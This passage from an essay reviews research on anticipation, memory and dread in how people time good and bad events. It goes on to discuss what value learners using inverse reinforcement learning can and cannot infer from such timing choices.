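| Anticipation (a) | Memory (m) | Numbers in brackets | Rising: 1, 2, 3 | Falling: 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

Loewenstein and Prelec also used anticipated and recollected utility to define net improvement, but they subtracted recollected from anticipated utility and halved the result. For the rising weekends, anticipated utility is 0×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 8 and recollected utility is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×3 = 4, so net improvement is 2. For the falling weekends it is −2. Because good memories lower net improvement, it can't be a sum of pleasures. Adding the two amounts would give 12 for either order.

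The formula describes what people prefer, so the subtraction is not an error. But if people care only about the pleasures of anticipation, experience and memory, their β has the same sign as a − m. The 77 percent of museum visitors with a positive β must therefore have given anticipation more weight than memory, or liked improvement for some other reason.

The arithmetic also holds only if a memory gives as much pleasure after forty years as after one. If the pleasure fades, memory has hardly any bearing on the order of a short series, and is a very weak reason to have the French dinner before the Greek one. Suppose remembering a dinner gives 1 unit of pleasure in the first year and 5 percent less each year after that. Someone with 40 years to live gets about 17.4 units. Having the dinner a month earlier adds one month of memory at the end of those 40 years, worth about 0.01 units. Putting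 off tonight's dinner by a month adds a month of anticipation just before the dinner, when anticipation is strongest.

It could matter much more over a lifetime. If memories fade at the same rate, a happy event at 20 gives someone who lives to 80 about 19 units of remembered pleasure, while the same event at 70 gives about 8. That favors the life with the blissful childhood over the one with the peaceful retirement, unless the pleasures of anticipation are stronger, as Rawls suggested.

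### How the present changes the past

In his 1987 paper, Loewenstein cited earlier work on utility from memory by the economist Charles Wolf. Economists routinely calculate what future events are worth today. In *The Present Value of the Past* (1969), Wolf argued that they should do the same for past events, because people care about those too. He gave past events less weight the longer ago they happened, using a "decay rate" that works like a discount rate.

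Wolf gave two reasons for the decay: memory is imperfect, and people may prefer a good event that happened yesterday to the same event two weeks ago. He admitted the rate is hard to measure. One of his rough indicators was how quickly journal articles stop citing older work. The rate can also be negative, since some events grow in memory.

His main point was that present actions can change the decay rate. Revisiting a place can make an old event vivid again. An aging athlete may cheerfully admit to playing badly now because the contrast makes his earlier performances look better and helps him enjoy remembering them.

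Improvement can have the opposite effect. Alexis de Tocqueville observed that discontent before the French Revolution was greatest in the parts of France where living standards had risen most. Wolf suggested that when people's circumstances improve, past injustice may become more painful to remember. They may take the improvement as an admission of how badly others treated them, or see more clearly that they need not have put up with it. If he is right, later improvement can make a bad beginning hurt more, which is the reverse of Velleman's idea that later success redeems earlier hardship. But Wolf was writing about injustice, not years of honest effort.

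A good past can also make the present feel worse. In "Utility from Memory and Anticipation", a 1992 chapter, the philosopher Jon Elster and Loewenstein argued that people get pleasure and pain from thinking about their past and future, and also from comparing the present with them. Tversky and Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, describe the same opposing effects of a happy event. It brings lasting happiness, which they call the endowment effect, but it also raises the standard by which people judge later events.

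If contrast with an earlier outcome reduces enjoyment in every later period by a share c of that outcome's value, then m becomes m − c. With anticipation at 0.1 and memory at 0.3, the falling weekends were better, but if c is 0.4, the net effect of a good past is −0.1 and the rising weekends are better. Someone who feels contrast this strongly has a reason to count a good past against a series, as Loewenstein and Prelec's formula does. But Novemsky and Ratner's participants expected a contrast between jellybeans and didn't feel it, so c may be close to zero for small pleasures.

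More recent economic models treat some purchases as "memorable goods", which people continue to enjoy through memory after using them up. *Memorable Consumption* explains that in the standard model, discounting favors spending now and interest favors spending later, and the usual result is perfectly smooth spending. Memory can justify a burst of spending instead. Putting a year's savings into a honeymoon can make sense if the couple enjoy remembering it for decades, even if it would be extravagant for two weeks' pleasure alone. Like furniture, the honeymoon gives longer service the earlier they buy it.

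Minardi and Savochkin (2019) likewise let utility in each period come partly from remembering the past. They object that psychologists' concepts of utility have no link to choices. But a model built on choices can't establish what people experience, because they could spend as if they valued memories and then rarely enjoy them.

### Ten forgotten hours or one remembered hour

The order people choose doesn't reveal how much they care about memory, because moving an event changes both the wait before it and the time left to remember it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that separates pain from the memory of it. A patient wakes in hospital and can't recall whether he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour tomorrow. Either way, a drug removes the memory afterwards. Parfit thought that people in this position would hope they had already had the ten-hour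 surgery.

*Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most adults in an earlier study by the same group preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future if they would never remember them. When the memories were about to return, the adults showed no clear preference, so the prospect of remembering pain must have mattered to some of them.

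In the new study, 325 adults imagined having a brain disease that comes in two forms. One requires an hour of intensely painful radiation, which the patient remembers after a night's sleep. The other requires ten hours, which the patient never remembers. Both treatments are completely effective and equally safe. Some people imagined that the treatment was already over, and others that it was still to come. The researchers asked either which news they hoped to hear or which patient they would rather be. These are the shares who preferred the ten forgotten hours:

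| Question | Treatment in the past | Treatment in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Which news do you hope to hear? | 41% | 14% |
| Which patient would you rather be? | 27% | 10% |

Few people would choose ten hours of pain they would forget over one hour they would remember. This is weaker evidence against the importance of memory than it seems, because even someone who counts every feeling should choose the remembered hour unless the memory would be as bad as nine more hours of pain. Ten hours of pain may also cause more dread than one.

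The difference between past and future is more informative. Shardlow and colleagues suggest that people give past pain less weight because it is over, while the memories are still to come. Memories of a future treatment are also still to come, but people may think about the treatment and neglect how they will remember it. If they plan pleasures the same way, they will count the savoring but not the memories, and so put treats off for too long. The study didn't test this, since it asked only about pain.

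In a second experiment, 89 adults answered the same question about news of a past treatment and could also say that they had no preference. Forty-seven percent preferred the remembered hour, 33 percent preferred the ten forgotten hours and 20 percent had no preference. The researchers then asked how long the preferred treatment would have to last before people changed their minds.

Of the 42 people who preferred one remembered hour of pain to ten forgotten hours, about a quarter would switch only if the remembered treatment also lasted ten hours. The memory mattered little to them except when the treatments were equally long. About 12 percent would switch at two hours. If they gave past pain its full weight, they thought remembering two hours of pain was at least as bad as eight more hours of it. Another quarter would never switch, even if both treatments lasted ten hours. They may have wanted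 to keep the memory. Six of the 42 said they would rather not forget parts of their life, even painful ones.

Of the 29 people who preferred the ten forgotten hours, about 60 percent would switch if the treatment lasted 25 hours, and about a quarter wouldn't switch even at 100 hours. Those who wouldn't switch at 100 hours are the most likely to give past pain no weight, and they made up only 8 percent of all participants. Ten of the 29 explained that if they couldn't remember the pain, in some sense it hadn't happened to them.

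No single value of m fits all these people. For some, a painful memory is worse than the pain itself, while others would rather have the memory than not. Their answers are also forecasts about an imaginary treatment, so the study has no reports of how often a real memory of it came back.

### What people go on to remember

People will give up a little money to recall good times. In an experiment by Speer and colleagues (*Remembrance of happy things past*), people chose between recalling a positive memory, such as a family vacation, and a neutral one, such as packing for a trip. Each memory came with a payment of 1 to 4 cents. When the payments were equal, people chose the positive memory 85 percent of the time. On average, they gave up 1.94 cents for it, nearly half of the highest payment.

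The feeling attached to negative memories also seems to fade more, and faster, than the feeling attached to positive ones, which sometimes grows (Hoehne and Zimprich, 2025, *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*). According to *In-Person and Online Studies Examining the Influence of Problem Solving*, researchers have detected this difference within 12 to 24 hours, and one study found that it increased over periods of up to four and a half years. Early research found that people recalled more pleasant events than unpleasant ones.

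Anticipation seems to have the opposite asymmetry, with dread stronger than savoring. Together, these findings suggest having both good and bad events early. Suppose a good event has an anticipation share of 0.05 and a memory share of 0.15, while a bad event has shares of 0.20 and 0.05. Both are then better sooner, because this leaves more time to enjoy remembering the good event and less time to dread the bad one.

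When a treat and a chore can't both come first, the better order depends on the sizes of the memory and anticipation effects. Suppose the treat is worth 10 and the chore −10, with one in each of two periods. Putting the chore first gives −10.5 + 10.5 = 0, while putting the treat first gives 11.5 − 12 = −0.5, so the chore should come first. If the memory share for the treat were 0.25 instead of 0.15, putting the treat first would give 12.5 − 12 = 0.5, and the treat should come first. The MIT students in Frederick and Loewenstein's study who scheduled more of both their headaches and their sushi dinners early would do well under either set of numbers. Ordinary impatience could also explain their choice for the sushi.

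People don't seem to expect bad feelings to fade this way. Participants in the studies in *Time heals all wounds?* expected that the feeling attached to a negative event would not have faded at all after a week, and that negative feelings would outlast positive ones. Someone who believes this will overestimate how long a painful filling will bother her afterwards, and so may be too willing to put it off.

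Remembering good times may not be very pleasant either. Nostalgia mixes affection for the past with longing for it, and psychoanalysts once associated it with depression (De Brigard 2018). Many of the experiments that found benefits asked people to write about their most nostalgic experience. *The Negative Interactive Effects of Nostalgia and Loneliness on Affect* points out that this probably differs a good deal from everyday nostalgia, which bad experiences can trigger. In *Experimental Testing of the Affective Consequences of Nostalgia*, people who recalled something nostalgic felt no better afterwards than people who recalled ordinary events.

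Good memories may help most when life is going badly. *The power of negative and positive episodic memories* describes an experiment in which Speer and Delgado put people through a stressful cold-water task while others watched and judged them. Those who then recalled positive memories had a smaller rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, and felt less bad than those who recalled neutral ones. A person can get this benefit only if the good times came before the bad ones.

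A good ending could still make a rising series better if people relive the ending more than the rest. In the example of the three weekends, with anticipation at 0.1 and memory at 0.3, the falling order was ahead by 0.8. Suppose that the last weekend in either order gives extra pleasure in later years equal to a share e of its value. The rising order then gains 3e and the falling order gains e, so the rising order is better if e is more than 0.4.

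The colonoscopy trial doesn't settle whether endings have such an effect, because the researchers didn't track how often patients thought about the procedure afterwards or how they felt when they did. A better test would randomly assign the order of events on real holidays. Over the following years, researchers would contact the travelers at random moments, as Kumar and colleagues did in their study of future purchases, and ask whether they were thinking about the trip and how they felt.

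## Whether anticipation counts when it is mistaken or can be changed

Looking forward to something can be a real pleasure even if the thing never happens. A child who keeps putting off eating her Halloween candy until next week may enjoy the thought of it for months before it goes stale and she throws it away. A patient can spend a month dreading an operation that turns out not to hurt. Their feelings belong in any record of how good or bad those months were. It is harder to say whether such feelings are good reasons to choose one date over another for an event.

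### The treat that keeps moving

Loewenstein calls the child's behavior "reverse time inconsistency" because she plans to eat the candy and then waits again, whereas economists usually study people who plan to wait and then give in early. In the earlier illustration of his model, a treat was worth 1 if taken at once and 1.21 if put off for a week. When the week is over, she faces the same choice between 1 and 1.21, so she has the same reason to wait.

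She might not even be worse off. Without discounting, a week of looking forward adds about 0.29, so eating the candy after one week gives 1.29. Five week-long waits give about 1.46, even if she then throws the candy away. But each wait is this pleasant only if she believes, wrongly every time, that she will eat the candy at the end of it.

Loewenstein doubts that people can usually keep this up. Someone who has broken her plan once may fail to convince herself that she will keep to the next date, and then she has nothing to savor and no reason to wait. If her confidence halved with each postponement, even an endless series of waits would add up to only about 0.59, less than the candy itself. She may also begin to doubt her other plans and enjoy looking forward to them less. These losses give her a reason to have the candy on the day she first chose.

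Outside commitments also help. Someone who has booked a table or invited friends to share the champagne can't easily move the date. People can also make side bets that add a penalty for changing the plan.

Some people still postpone things indefinitely. Loewenstein thinks that workers who hoard vacation days may be savoring the days they have saved. He suggests that savings can also be a "licence to savour" everything the money could buy. This pleasure needn't involve a mistake, since a worker who imagines a trip to Italy really could take it. But imagining the trip doesn't give her any rest, so an exhausted worker has a better reason to commit to a date than a wine collector does.

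### Expectations that have to come true

In *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, Kőszegi (2009) works out what people can look forward to if they correctly predict their own behavior. In a personal equilibrium, a person expects to make a certain choice and, given that expectation, still wants to make it.

One of his examples is a woman who plans to eat out. Expecting a light meal and eating it is worth 2 to her, and expecting a rich meal and eating it is worth 1. Expecting a light meal and then eating the rich one is worth 3. At the restaurant, she prefers the rich meal whatever she expected. She knows this, so she can't expect the light meal, and she ends up with 1. A restaurant that served only light meals would give her 2. Her preferences are the same before and during the meal, but by the time she orders, her choice can no longer affect how she felt beforehand.

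Expectations can also do harm when they are accurate. Someone who is pessimistic about her life may lack the energy to study or exercise, and things then go as badly as she feared. Her belief is true, so she can't be helped by correcting a mistake. But if she had been optimistic, she might have had the energy to study or exercise, and her optimism might have turned out to be accurate too.

Changing a person's options might help her. Kőszegi imagines a basketball player recovering from knee surgery. If she could train half-heartedly, she can't believe that she will train hard, and she ends up not training at all, which is worth 4 to her. If she can't train half-heartedly but could work with a motivating trainer, she trains hard by herself, which is worth 16. She never uses the trainer, but knowing that she could rules out giving up.

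### Pleasant beliefs that are false

In his lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) explains a model he and John Leahy published in 2001. People in the model care about what they believe while they wait, as well as what finally happens, so they can have a reason to avoid information.

Suppose a woman has an even chance of developing an incurable disease in ten years. Learning now that she will stay healthy is worth 1, and learning now that she will be ill is worth 0. If she stays untested and turns out to be healthy, years of doubt lower the value from 1 to 0.9. If she stays untested and turns out to be ill, years of hope raise it from 0 to 0.2. Staying untested is then worth 0.55 on average, and taking the test is worth 0.5. She should take the test if doubt would lower the first value by more than hope would raise the second.

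She isn't deceiving herself, because as far as she can know, her chances are even. Her reason for avoiding the test would be weaker if early treatment could help. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) studies how disclosing information could lead a patient who avoids tests to accept one, with the aim of improving his chance of survival.

Other people both avoid the truth and hold a false belief. *Subjective functions* cites evidence that people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

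In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) argue that some false optimism can make a life better. Suppose each percentage point of overconfidence adds 1 unit of pleasant anticipation. Overconfidence also worsens decisions, but a decision that is only slightly off is almost as good as the best one. The loss might be 0.05 units for one point, 5 for ten and 20 for twenty. Ten points then gives the largest net gain, 5 units, while twenty gives none. They conclude that accurate beliefs are best only if anticipation doesn't count toward well-being.

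They defend the pleasant belief but not the choices that follow from it, because in their model any change in behavior caused by a false belief makes the person worse off. A man who wrongly expects to be rich may enjoy his thirties more, but he saves too little.

Their examples also leave out disappointment. Kőszegi describes an employee who knows that her bonus will be either $10,000 or $20,000. If she minds disappointment more than she likes pleasant surprises, she will want to learn the amount early. For the same reason, if she persuades herself that she will get $20,000 and the smaller check arrives, her disappointment could outweigh the pleasure of having looked forward to the larger one.

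People can't knowingly choose a false belief, so their own choices don't reveal whether they would want one. Kőszegi compares someone who cares only about what happens with someone who cares only about what she expects. The two make the same choices as long as their expectations are accurate. To distinguish them, one would have to ask a representative who knew what each cared about and could decide what to tell them.

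### What a kind doctor can keep quiet

Doctors are sometimes in the position of that representative. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much an expert should tell someone whose feelings depend on the answer. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, set out the example. A patient needs an operation that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which it is and cares only about the patient's welfare. If p is the chance the patient gives to a low-risk operation, an anxious patient's feelings beforehand are worth:

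a × p − b × (p − ½)²

The first part means that good news feels better than bad. The second means that, apart from this, she is most comfortable when she doesn't know. If a and b are both 2, not knowing is worth 1, good news 1.5 and bad news −0.5. The news is worth 0.5 on average, so she would rather not hear it.

But a doctor with good news can raise the anxious patient's utility from 1 to 1.5 by telling her. The patient knows this, so she takes silence as bad news and feels as bad as if she had been told. So the doctor ends up telling everyone. She would be better off with a doctor she could trust to keep a promise never to discuss the risk.

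A doctor's silence is more comforting if the doctor might really not know. Kőszegi, in *Emotional Agency* (2006), shows that a doctor in this position will share good news but hide bad news by pretending to have none, unless the patient's ignorance would lead to a very harmful mistake.

In Kőszegi's model, when a patient can't verify what the doctor tells her, the doctor can in effect communicate only by recommending a treatment. A kind doctor will lean toward the treatment that suggests good news, and may recommend fighting an advanced cancer when palliative care would be better. Patients who understand this don't feel more hopeful on average, and some get the wrong treatment. The model doesn't cover more trusting patients, who might be comforted.

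Doctors may also misjudge what a patient wants to know. Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2011), in *The supply of information in an emotional setting*, give the example of a heart patient who has a 40 percent chance of living two years and a 60 percent chance of living ten if he follows medical advice. Some patients want to know those odds, while others would rather hear only the average, 6.8 years. In their model, a patient disregards the advice if the doctor misjudges which he prefers.

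### Frightening people for their own good

One can also change how someone feels about the future without changing what she believes. The chair that gives student drivers a five-mile-an-hour crash is one attempt. Loewenstein describes others, including a documentary in which prisoners harassed teenagers to show them what prison was like, and a television advertisement in which a young couple turned down a retirement plan and then grew old in increasing poverty. He gives no evidence that any of these worked.

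Caplin's slides include a model of how taking a precaution affects fear, based on a theory of Kim Witte's. Fear depends on how likely the harm is and how much attention people pay to it. Taking a precaution lowers the risk but may also remind people of the danger. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, which produces 20 units of fear, and taking a precaution makes people pay 50 percent more attention to the danger. A precaution that cuts the risk to 5 percent lowers fear to 7.5, but one that cuts it only to 16 percent raises fear to 24.

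A message that doubles everyone's attention doubles all these numbers, so it strengthens both the reason to take the effective precaution and the reason to avoid the weak one. The crash chair is therefore more likely to help if students think careful driving makes them much safer. It only adds dread for students who would have driven carefully anyway.

There is no correct amount of dread for a given risk, so a patient's dread can seem out of proportion even when she has no false belief to correct.

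### Moving the event, reassuring the person or withholding the date

Making an appointment earlier relieves dread whatever its cause. It can help a patient who knows exactly how a filling feels and still can't stop thinking about it. But she may have less time to prepare, and a clinic with one early appointment can give it to her only by making someone else wait. A patient who is afraid because she expects more pain than she will feel will be just as afraid next time.

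Reassurance takes little effort and may last, but it has to work very well to be better than an earlier date. In the example of the two dental appointments, waiting saved 210 point-minutes of pain but could add 9,600 point-minutes of worry. Reassurance would have to remove almost 98 percent of that worry for waiting to be the better choice. If the patient worried at a level of only 1 for ten minutes a day, the total would be 320 point-minutes, and removing a little over a third of it would be enough.

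Accurate reassurance can also go wrong. *Case and Commentary* (2015), in the AMA Journal of Ethics, describes Ms. Chen, a healthy but extremely anxious patient who is afraid of dying in surgery. Her doctor wonders whether to leave out the small risk of death from the anesthetic. Hearing how small the risk is might correct her estimate of it but might also make death easier to picture. If the doctor leaves it out, Ms. Chen will consent without knowing about a risk that matters to her.

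*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* considers the related question of whether to tell patients that a diagnosis is uncertain. It concludes that the likely consequences often favor telling them, even if they worry, but notes that doctors can't easily predict how a particular patient will react.

Withholding the date of an operation keeps a patient from counting down to it, but may only spread her dread over more days. Suppose a patient who knows the date feels 10 units of dread, all on the day before. If she knows only that the operation will be on one of the next ten days, and her dread is proportional to the chance that it is tomorrow, she feels 1 unit at first and more each day as the remaining dates run out. On average, her total is still 10 units. It could be higher, since people waiting for shocks felt more fear when they couldn't tell when the shock would come.

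Secrecy helps more if she can forget about the operation. Harris's respondents may have hoped for a similar benefit when they chose to learn how much a vaccination would hurt just before receiving it. If a patient doesn't need time to prepare, she can get this benefit without deception by asking the clinic to tell her the date only the day before.

### Whether the cause of a feeling matters

Suppose a clinic has one early appointment and two patients who will sleep equally badly from dread until they are treated. One correctly expects a painful procedure. The other expects pain too, but his procedure will be painless, and nobody has been able to convince him of this. His mistake doesn't make him suffer any less, so it would be unfair to put him second because of it.

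Now suppose a nurse could convince him in five minutes that his fear of pain is mistaken. Giving him the early appointment would then be a waste, because the other patient can't be helped this way. He would probably agree once he knew the truth, since he wanted the earlier date only because he expected pain. Moving his appointment without correcting him would leave his false belief in place. The clinic should therefore talk to him first, and count his distress in full if he still can't sleep.

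With savoring, correcting the mistake takes away a pleasure. Suppose a woman is looking forward to a concert, and her friend learns that the organizers have canceled it. If pleasures count even when they rest on a mistake, the friend has some reason to say nothing. The friend also has practical reasons to tell her, since she may buy a train ticket or turn down other invitations, and a later disappointment may be worse. But if she is dying and will not live until the concert date, those practical reasons mostly disappear. Someone who cares only about experienced utility should let her go on looking forward to it, while someone who thinks that knowing the truth is good for her in itself may still want to tell her.

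## What a value learner can infer from timing choices

The friend who hears about the canceled concert knows what the woman believes and can see how she feels, but a value learner often has only a record of what people chose. The usual way to learn from such a record is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each situation and action) that would explain the person's behavior. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists work on nearly the same problem under another name. In both fields, the right reward function is hard to identify because more than one can explain the same behavior.

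### Four people with one discount rate

A formula in *Why wait?* shows how this problem arises with dread. Suppose a loss is T days away, the person discounts the future at a rate g per day, and each day of waiting causes dread equal to a share k of the loss. Compared with the same loss today, the delayed loss has a weight of:

e^(−gT) + (k/g)(1 − e^(−gT))

The first term is the discounted loss, and the second is the dread added up over the wait, also discounted. Now take four people who all discount at 0.05 a day and face a loss in 20 days. A learner that ignores dread will attribute the whole weight to discounting:

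| Dread per day (k) | Weight of the loss | Discount rate the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| 0.025 | 0.68 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −0.014 |

The learner gets only the first person right. It infers that the second is unusually patient, that the third doesn't care when things happen, and that the fourth cares more about the future than the present. If it planned the fourth person's spending with the rate it inferred for her, it would delay things she would rather have now.

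Adding dread to the learner's model helps, but observing choices at a single delay isn't enough to identify a person's discount rate and dread. A weight of 0.68 at 20 days fits the original person, but it also fits someone who discounts at 0.10 and has a k of about 0.063. Choices at a second delay can distinguish these two people. At 100 days, the weight is about 0.50 for the original person, 0.63 for the second person and 0.15 for someone who feels no dread and discounts at 0.019. With enough choices, and if the formula has the right shape, the learner can estimate both g and k.

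Even then, the value learner can't determine what k stands for. The person would make the same choices whether k is distress she will feel, distress she wrongly expects to feel, or the value she puts on having a bad thing behind her.

### One choice that fits opposite facts

Suppose a patient can have a pain of 10 today or a pain of 9 in ten days, and she chooses today. Ignoring discounting, her choice makes sense if she expects 0.3 units of dread a day, because waiting would then mean 9 units of pain plus 3 of dread, or 12 in total. If she is right, choosing today spares her 2 units. But if she would have felt only 0.05 a day, the total for waiting would have been 9.5, and her choice made her worse off by 0.5. She breaks even at 0.1 a day, and her choice doesn't show whether the dread she would have felt was above or below that.

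A learner that can't tell whether her forecast is right may still have good reason to copy her choice. Copying gains 2 if the forecast is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, so it is better on average if she is more than 20 percent likely to be right. If the later pain were 7.5 instead of 9, she would still choose today, because she would expect 10.5 of pain and dread from waiting. But copying her would then gain only 0.5 if she is right and lose 2 if she is wrong, so she would have to be more than 80 percent likely to be right.

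Choices don't even reveal which moments are bad. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior doesn't fully determine the reward function, even when the learner knows the discount rate and the effects of every action. Adding an amount of reward to each situation, which the person gains on entering it and gives back on leaving, doesn't change her best choices.

For the patient, one reward function might subtract 0.3 for each day of waiting and 9 for the filling. Another might subtract nothing until she has the filling, then 9 plus 0.3 for each day she waited. Both subtract 12 in total if she waits ten days, and both predict the same choices. But an assistant using the first would try to keep her busy during the wait, while one using the second would ask the dentist for a stronger anesthetic.

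Missing information makes timing choices even harder to interpret. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints missing from the data. A patient who takes today's dental appointment because she is traveling next week may seem to have chosen it to shorten her dread.

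### Rewards that depend on the past

In most reward learning, the reward at each step depends only on the present situation and action. A preference for improvement doesn't fit this, because a mediocre weekend counts for more after a bad one than after a good one. Modeling it requires a reward that also depends on earlier events, called a non-Markovian reward. So does modeling dread, since a patient's distress on an ordinary Tuesday depends on the appointment she made last week.

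Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built models that learn rewards that depend on earlier events, using a single score for each whole sequence. The model updates a summary of what has happened at every step, and the reward for that step depends on the situation, the action and the summary. Training adjusts both the rewards and the way the model summarizes so that the rewards in each sequence add up to its score.

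They tested this on simulated tasks. In one, an agent earns points for reaching a treasure only if it has already collected a key, but the data include only the agent's location. The average squared error in predicting the total score was about 7.8 for a model without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 for three models with it. The experiments show that a model can find a dependence on history when there is one. But a program generated the scores, so the experiments don't show how much people's ratings depend on history.

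They also don't show what such a dependence would mean. Early and colleagues say that the summary could hold a person's preferences about order, the effect of past events on her mood, or biases in how she turns a series of moments into a rating, and that the same equation covers all three. They add that it makes no technical difference whether the hidden information is in the person's mind or in surroundings that only she can see. They leave it to others to decide whether a system that has learned a bias should maximize rewards with or without it, but they think the model has to include the bias either way.

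One of the uses they suggest is a holiday planner trained on customers' star ratings. It could learn that some moments affect ratings more than others, and spend more of the budget on those. Suppose travelers enjoy each of five days at a level from 0 to 10, and the number of stars is half the average of the best day and the last day. Real ratings probably give the other days some weight, but the extreme case makes the problem easy to see:

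| Enjoyment on each day | Total enjoyment | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 30 | 3.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 6, 9 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 22 | 5 |

Moving the best day to the end adds a star to a holiday's rating without making any day better. A planner that maximizes ratings will choose the third holiday, which gets the highest rating but is the least enjoyable.

The rewards that the model learns could hide this. The model could divide the second holiday's 4.5 stars among the days by giving each day the change it makes to the rating so far, which is 2.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. These rewards add up to the rating, but they give nothing to the second and third days, which the traveler enjoyed as much as the first.

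The second holiday might still be better than the first if travelers spend the week looking forward to the last day or remember it fondly for years. To find out, the planner would need reports from before, during and after the trip.

Robotics researchers have made a related assumption. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the moments when people step in to correct a robot as evidence of what they want. One of its hypotheses, inspired by research on peaks and endings, is that the robot's behavior seems best at some earlier point and then gets worse until the person intervenes. This could accurately describe when people step in even if the peak has no special importance to them.

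### Assuming biases and trying to learn them

An older approach is to decide in advance which mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. In one example, someone eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts. Their model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, because she may have given in to temptation when the donuts were close.

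A few choices can often be explained in several ways. Someone who takes a long route to the café may be avoiding the donut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues see it as a strength that their model, like human judges, keeps such explanations open.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't make people hurry to the dentist, so this model could explain such a choice only as noise, a false belief or an unusual preference. It would be easy to add dread and bad forecasts as possible causes, but the learner would then have several explanations for the same choice, and which one it favored would depend on its starting assumptions.

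Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her wishes into actions, including all her biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. A patient who always takes the first appointment may want to suffer as little as possible and be good at choosing how. She may want only to take first appointments. Or she may want to suffer as much as possible but always choose the opposite of what she wants.

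Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations like the second are among the simplest, and that the third is about as simple as the first. Watching her in more situations doesn't help either, because the learner has to start with assumptions it can't get from her behavior, such as that pain is bad for her. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

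In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) studied how few assumptions a learner needs to infer what people want from biased choices. They assumed that people plan the same way in similar tasks, and either that people choose fairly well or that the learner already knows what they want in some tasks. In simulations, learning a bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one, but errors in the neural network that did the planning outweighed the benefit.

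Their second option suits timing choices. If a patient reports her feelings during five waits, and the learner assumes she wants to feel as good as possible, it can infer roughly what she wanted in those five cases. If she expected far more dread than she felt in all five, the learner can predict the same error in a sixth.

### What newer work adds

Later work has looked for information to narrow down the possibilities. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study how people compare short stretches of behavior, such as a few moves in a chess game. They assume that a person judges a stretch by what happens in it plus what she expects to follow. Their model estimates the two parts separately, so it can learn that a player only wants to win, even if she favors capturing the queen and is wrong about how much that helps.

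This could separate a patient's dislike of pain from a false belief about how much a filling will hurt, but it wouldn't catch an error about the wait. If she compares stretches of time that include days of waiting and overestimates how bad those days feel, the model will treat her error as part of what she wants.

A learner can also record why someone wants something. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a woman who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign a value to being vaccinated, but it can't record her reason. If a learner records that a patient wants an early appointment to avoid dread, it can predict that she will care less about the date if she will be too busy that month to think about the appointment. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value is based on a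 false belief.

The latest results confirm that observing choices isn't always enough to detect a user's mistakes. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study users who repeatedly choose between options and learn how often each one works. Suppose an option works half the time, but a user mistakes one failure in five for a success. To her it seems to work 60 percent of the time, so she acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish two such users by their actions alone. In their simulations, an observer who could also see the real outcomes soon told them apart. For timing choices, a value learner could use reports of how a wait felt in place of those outcomes.

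Biechy and colleagues also show that a system can detect some biases by intervening. If the system makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on that option, while a user who discounts evidence against her beliefs keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to distinguish the two with high confidence. But the test misses some fixed biases, and they think even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in real use. They want to strictly ban made-up outcomes and allow tests only with consent and low stakes.

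People may also still be learning what they like while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that can assume only that a person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks toward zero with experience. The paper shows that the system can find her best option by copying her latest choice, but that no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better that option is. An assistant could then learn that a patient is better off with early appointments, but not whether she needs them more than another patient does.

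How fast people choose might help a value learner infer their preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model can't adapt to every new person from choices alone, but can if it also has response times, since people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. But a patient who takes the first free appointment in half a second may be acting out of dread or out of habit.

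### Four tests

Asking people how they feel and varying what they know would give better evidence than speed. No test avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result completely, because the learner still has to assume that people who say they are miserable usually are, though most people would accept that assumption.

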